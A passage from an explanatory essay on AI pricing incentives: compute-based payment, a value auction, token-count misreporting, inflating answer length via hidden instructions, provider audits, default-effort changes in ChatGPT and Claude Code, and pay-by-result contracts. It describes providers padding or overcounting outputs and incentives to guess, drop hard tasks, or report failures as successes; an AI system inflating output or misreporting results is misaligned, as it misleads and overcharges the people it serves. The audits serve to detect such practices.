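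The user's only alternative, provider B, is worse. B's best offer would leave the user with a net gain of about $0.38, so A can use its expensive mode and keep the user. If B could offer a net gain of $0.60, A would have to use its cheap mode to keep the user.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove a general version of this. In an equilibrium, no provider can earn more by changing only its own level of computation. When users always pick the best value, the provider that can offer the highest value serves everyone in equilibrium. It uses the most computation it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make. Competition therefore limits the waste to the gap between the best provider and the next best. They also prove that providers that keep making profitable changes, one at a time, will reach an equilibrium.

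The result assumes that a provider makes more profit on an answer when it uses more computation. This is true if the provider sells every token for more than it costs to generate, but not if customers pay a flat subscription. It is also doubtful when the provider's hardware is fully booked, because an extra token for one customer then replaces one that another customer would have bought at the same price.

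The model also assumes that the provider chooses the amount of computation. In practice, a developer picks an effort setting, but the provider determines how many tokens its AI system typically uses at each setting, so the provider keeps much of that control.

### How large the waste might be

To estimate the loss, the researchers simulated markets with real models and real token prices. In one, nine small Llama and Qwen models competed to answer grade-school mathematics problems, each using best-of-N with up to 64 responses per question. The best possible choices would have given 19% more welfare than the equilibrium. In a market of three small reasoning models, the gain would have been only about 0.6%.

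The 19% figure is a weak guide to current markets, because the nine models don't reason before answering and the researchers assumed the 25% margin instead of observing providers' costs. The 0.6% figure may be too low, because a real provider can choose from a much wider range of thinking lengths than the researchers compared. They couldn't control how long the reasoning models thought, so they sorted each model's ordinary answers by length and treated the longest fifth as the highest setting.

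The loss also depends on how much a right answer is worth. The paper gives a value of $0.008 for each percentage point of accuracy, but its results are consistent only if perfect accuracy was worth $0.008 per question. Users in the nine-model market paid an average of $0.0012 per question, or about 15% of that value. If a right answer were worth a dollar, the same spending on tokens would hardly matter.

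### An auction that pays for value

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose replacing payment for computation with an auction. The user sends sample questions to a platform, and each provider bids a level of quality and a price. The platform chooses the bid with the highest value, meaning quality in dollars minus price. The user then pays

*quality of the winner's answers − value of the runner-up's bid*

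In the example, A would bid its 70% mode at cost, which offers a value of $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15. B's best bid is worth $0.50, so A wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, for a profit of $0.65. If A used its 90% mode, it would receive $1.30 but spend $1, for a profit of $0.30. Under this rule, each extra point of accuracy earns A exactly what it is worth to the user, so A has no reason to add accuracy that costs more than that.

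Total welfare is now $1.15, the highest possible, but A gets the benefit. The user's net gain is $0.50, less than the $0.55 in the ordinary market. In the simulations, however, users' net gain was higher than when they paid for computation, by 29% in the market of nine models and by 2.8% in the market of three.

The auction works only if the platform can measure quality, which is feasible for programs that have to pass tests but much harder for advice or essays. A provider might also exaggerate its quality to win, so the authors add a version in which the platform grades some of the winner's responses and bases the payment on the measured quality. Suppose B claims 95% accuracy at a price of $0.50 and wins, then delivers 50%. Its answers are worth $1.00 and A's losing bid was worth $1.15, so the payment is −$0.15, and B would owe the user 15 cents on top of the $0.50 it spent. The authors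 warn that providers could still collude, because each one's payment depends on the others' bids.

### Charging for tokens the model never generated

Customers who pay by the token also have to trust the provider's token count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could charge for four by reporting "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would still see the same word.

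A rule requiring providers to publish the model's probability for each token would expose the least plausible ways of splitting an output into tokens. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, but a shortcut can find profitable ones. In tests on a small Llama model that picked each token from the likeliest candidates, a provider using the shortcut could overcharge by up to 11.2% when those candidates covered 99% of the probability, but by at most 0.28% when they covered 90%. The shortcut worked only at settings that make the model's word choices unusually varied, such as those common in creative writing.

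Their remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that, among rules that add up a price for each token, only this one removes the incentive to misreport. At Anthropic's estimate of 3.5 characters per token, $40 per million tokens would become about $11.40 per million characters, and "Damascus" would cost the same however the provider split it. The provider could keep its average margin, but it would earn more on text with long tokens and less on text with short ones. Charging by the character doesn't discourage long answers, and customers can't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

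Competition can make providers more tempted to overreport tokens. A provider could advertise half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. It would earn as much from each answer as its rival and attract customers with the lower list price.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for whether a provider misreports token counts. An auditor sends questions to the provider and compares each reported count with an estimate of how many tokens the model would normally use for the text of the response. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the reported count is above the estimate and falls when it is below. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, the level at which the auditor raises an alarm. In experiments,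 the test caught simulated misreporting within about 70 responses. It requires the model's token probabilities, so it suits open models, or closed ones whose providers must give a trusted auditor access.

Both papers simulate the misreporting themselves. They establish that a provider could overcharge in this way, and neither accuses any company of doing it.

### Making the model write more

A provider can also count tokens honestly but have the model generate more of them than the task needs. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of doing this on four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The simplest adds a hidden instruction to give fuller explanations. Others rewrite the user's question or retrain the model. On average, every method made the answers at least ten times as long, and accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. With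 the hidden instruction, accuracy rose slightly, and another language model judged 97% of the responses to be natural.

The multiples are so large partly because the questions were multiple-choice and the normal answers were short. The biggest increase was 720-fold, and the researchers capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so that model's normal answers must have averaged fewer than six tokens. A provider couldn't lengthen a 2,000-token report by nearly as large a multiple without the customer noticing.

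Customers can't tell from length alone whether a provider has lengthened an answer, because they don't know how long it would otherwise have been. Chen and colleagues based an audit on the fact that once one method has lengthened an answer, a further push for length adds much less. The audit sends 20 questions twice, once as they are and once with a request for a longer answer. If the request adds little or nothing on several questions, the audit raises an alarm. In tests where the provider lengthened anything from none to all of its answers, the alarm went off 85% of the time on average. False alarms averaged below 2%, though they reached 7% for one model with a harmless system prompt.

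The researchers then audited 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's models and flagged seven, though they stress that this doesn't prove deliberate inflation. Six of the seven had the lowest score that triggers a flag. All seven advertised GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.6 Luna, while the four services advertising the older GPT-4o-mini all scored zero. The seven may have been flagged because newer models respond less to a request for length than the open models on which the researchers set the threshold. But two services advertising GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 and 0, and the model alone can't explain that difference if both services really supplied that model. Running the audit on OpenAI's own service would help to separate these explanations.

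Chen and colleagues also cite audits of commercial gateways, which resell access to other companies' models. The audits found bills that deviated by up to 62.8% and gateways that had silently substituted other models. They are better evidence of actual overcharging than the simulations, but they cover resellers, and some of the deviations could be mistakes. None of this evidence covers the large developers' hidden reasoning tokens, which make up much of the bill for difficult questions.

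### What a subscription does to the price of a token

A subscriber pays nothing for an extra token until they reach the plan's usage limit. Suppose a plan includes 1 million tokens a month, and a request uses 20,000 tokens at high effort and 8,000 at medium. Someone who makes 30 requests a month uses 600,000 tokens at high effort and 240,000 at medium, so making medium the default saves the provider more than half the computation. Someone who always uses the full allowance gets 50 answers at high effort or 125 at medium, and may or may not prefer more answers to better ones. Lower effort saves the provider no computation on that subscriber, who uses 1 million tokens either way.

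The provider's incentive can reverse once a subscriber passes the plan's usage limit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe an especially fast version of GPT-6 Astra for subscribers who pay $500 a month. It uses the plan's allowance first, then credits the subscriber has bought. When a subscriber is buying credits or considering a bigger plan, longer reasoning brings in revenue, as it does under payment per token.

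### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that automatically selected whether to send a question to a reasoning model. The router was unpopular at first (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Within a week of the launch, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's stated reason was "to maximise choice", according to the release note reproduced in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*.

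Others offered different explanations for OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-5 router. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, which credits WIRED with spotting the change, attributes it in the headline to cutting costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points to people's expectation that faster means better.

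Saving money is a plausible motive, since every reasoning token for a free user is a cost to OpenAI, and the change applied only to the people who paid least. But OpenAI was also concerned about delay. In September 2025, it had lowered the default thinking time for subscribers to Plus, a more expensive plan, because some users found the answers slow. Either motive would explain the change, so we can't tell from the change alone which one mattered more.

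A router that sends only the hard questions to a reasoning model roughly follows the theory of the value of computation, if it can tell which ones are hard. Whatever the motive, withdrawing the router moved that difficult judgment from the system to the user. Under the new default, free users get a quick answer unless they recognise that a question needs more thought, and people who don't know a subject often can't.

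Free and paying users now also get different models. Since October 2026, ordinary chats have used GPT-6 Luna on the free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol on most other plans. OpenAI charges developers a twentieth as much for Luna's input as for Sol's.

### Default effort in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar decision in more detail. In February 2026, Anthropic set the default effort for Claude Opus 4.6 to high in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks, and it made users' allowances last longer.

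Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make it clearer that users could raise the effort, but most stayed on medium. On April 7 Anthropic reversed the decision, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". By late April the default was xhigh for Claude Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

Two other changes make the effect of the lower default harder to isolate. From March 26 to April 10, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and from April 16 to April 20, an instruction to write less lowered the quality of its code. Only the lower default was in force between March 4 and March 26, so complaints from those weeks are the best evidence that it mattered.

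A lower default would also have reduced Anthropic's costs for subscribers who don't use up their allowances, but nothing in the account shows that this was the aim. Users had already raised the reasons given in the account. The episode is better evidence of how much a default matters. Most users didn't run the one command that would have restored high effort, so Anthropic's choice set how much computation they got.

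### Payment by result

Under payment by result, the provider earns a fee for each verified success. It gains by continuing to compute as long as

*fee × expected increase in the chance of success > cost of the computation*

A provider paid only for success follows the value-of-computation rule, with the fee in place of the user's payoff. Padding and misreporting earn nothing, because tokens are only a cost to the provider. Artola Velasco and colleagues report that Saig and colleagues proposed pay-for-performance pricing to deter providers from charging for one model while secretly running a cheaper one. Under this pricing, the provider can gain from the switch only when the cheaper model succeeds nearly as often.

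The provider will work as hard as the user would want only if the fee equals the full value of a success, which would leave the user with nothing. The auction described above avoids this by paying the full value of the winner's answers minus a fixed amount, $0.50 in the example. An ordinary contract could do the same if the provider paid the user a fixed sum for the right to take on the work.

A provider paid only for correct answers earns nothing for an honest "I don't know" or a wrong answer, just as right-or-wrong marking in training gives no credit for either. The provider then earns more by guessing than by abstaining. A penalty for wrong answers would correct this by making low-confidence guesses unprofitable.

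The provider may also give up too readily on hard tasks. Suppose an attempt costs $0.50 and has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem worth $10 to the user. The attempt is worth $1 on average, so the user would want it. But a provider paid $1 per success would expect to receive only 10 cents and would decline. The fee would have to exceed $5 for the provider to expect a profit. If the fee is the same for every task, the provider drops the hardest ones, which raises its success rate on the tasks it accepts.

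These contracts also need a way to judge success. If the user decides, they can avoid paying by denying that the answer was good, while a provider can report failures as successes. An automatic rule can miss what the user cares about. Suppose a customer-service contract counts a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for a human. A customer who gives up in frustration then counts as a success, and the provider earns more by making humans hard to reach.

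In the auction, the platform does the grading, and it can reduce the work by grading only a random sample. The provider is still paid the right amount on average if the grades are accurate on average, but they won't be if the grader overrates long explanations. Training rewards have the same weakness. Payment by result therefore suits tasks such as programming, where tests can catch most failures, better than open-ended advice.

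### How far competition and reputation help

Providers that charge by the token don't act as if they only wanted to sell more tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results "with fewer output tokens". Rojas reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. According to Willison, the price of ordinary tokens fell by 20% and that of repeated input by 60%. Neither cut is large enough to explain a saving of more than two thirds, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens. This fits the market model, in which competition from a close rival limits how many tokens a provider wastes.

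That pressure depends on customers comparing the cost of a finished task, which takes more effort than comparing price lists. Large customers can make that comparison. Smaller ones can set spending limits, which cap the loss but don't reveal whether a provider is padding its answers. Reputation probably restrains little-known resellers least, because they can reopen under another name.

Subscribers got Anthropic to restore Claude Code's higher default after nearly five weeks of complaints. But those users were programmers who worked with the tool regularly and could see when its code failed. Even so, Anthropic says it had trouble telling the early reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Regular public testing could shorten the delay, and Artola Velasco and colleagues point to a website that already tracks Claude Code's performance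 over time.

OpenAI also reversed a planned cut to a subscription. In September 2026 it told some subscribers to its $200 plan that their allowance would shrink, but a month later it cancelled the cut and doubled the allowances on its $100 and $500 plans. It gave no reason, so complaints, competition or cheaper computation could explain the change.

Free users have less influence because the provider loses no subscription fee when they leave. They also find it hard to notice when the system thinks too little. Someone who asks a single factual question and gets a quick wrong answer may never learn that a slower one would have been right. The provider has some reason to impress free users, since they might subscribe later, but it also has a reason to keep its most careful answers for people who already pay.

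Competition can reduce effort when providers are paid by result. If they compete by cutting the fee per success, each improvement in the chance of success earns them less. In the table at the start of this section, cutting the fee from $1 to 60 cents turns a 3.6-cent gain from a worthwhile step into a 0.4-cent loss. Users who choose the lowest fee without comparing success rates will therefore get less thinking than they would have been willing to pay for.
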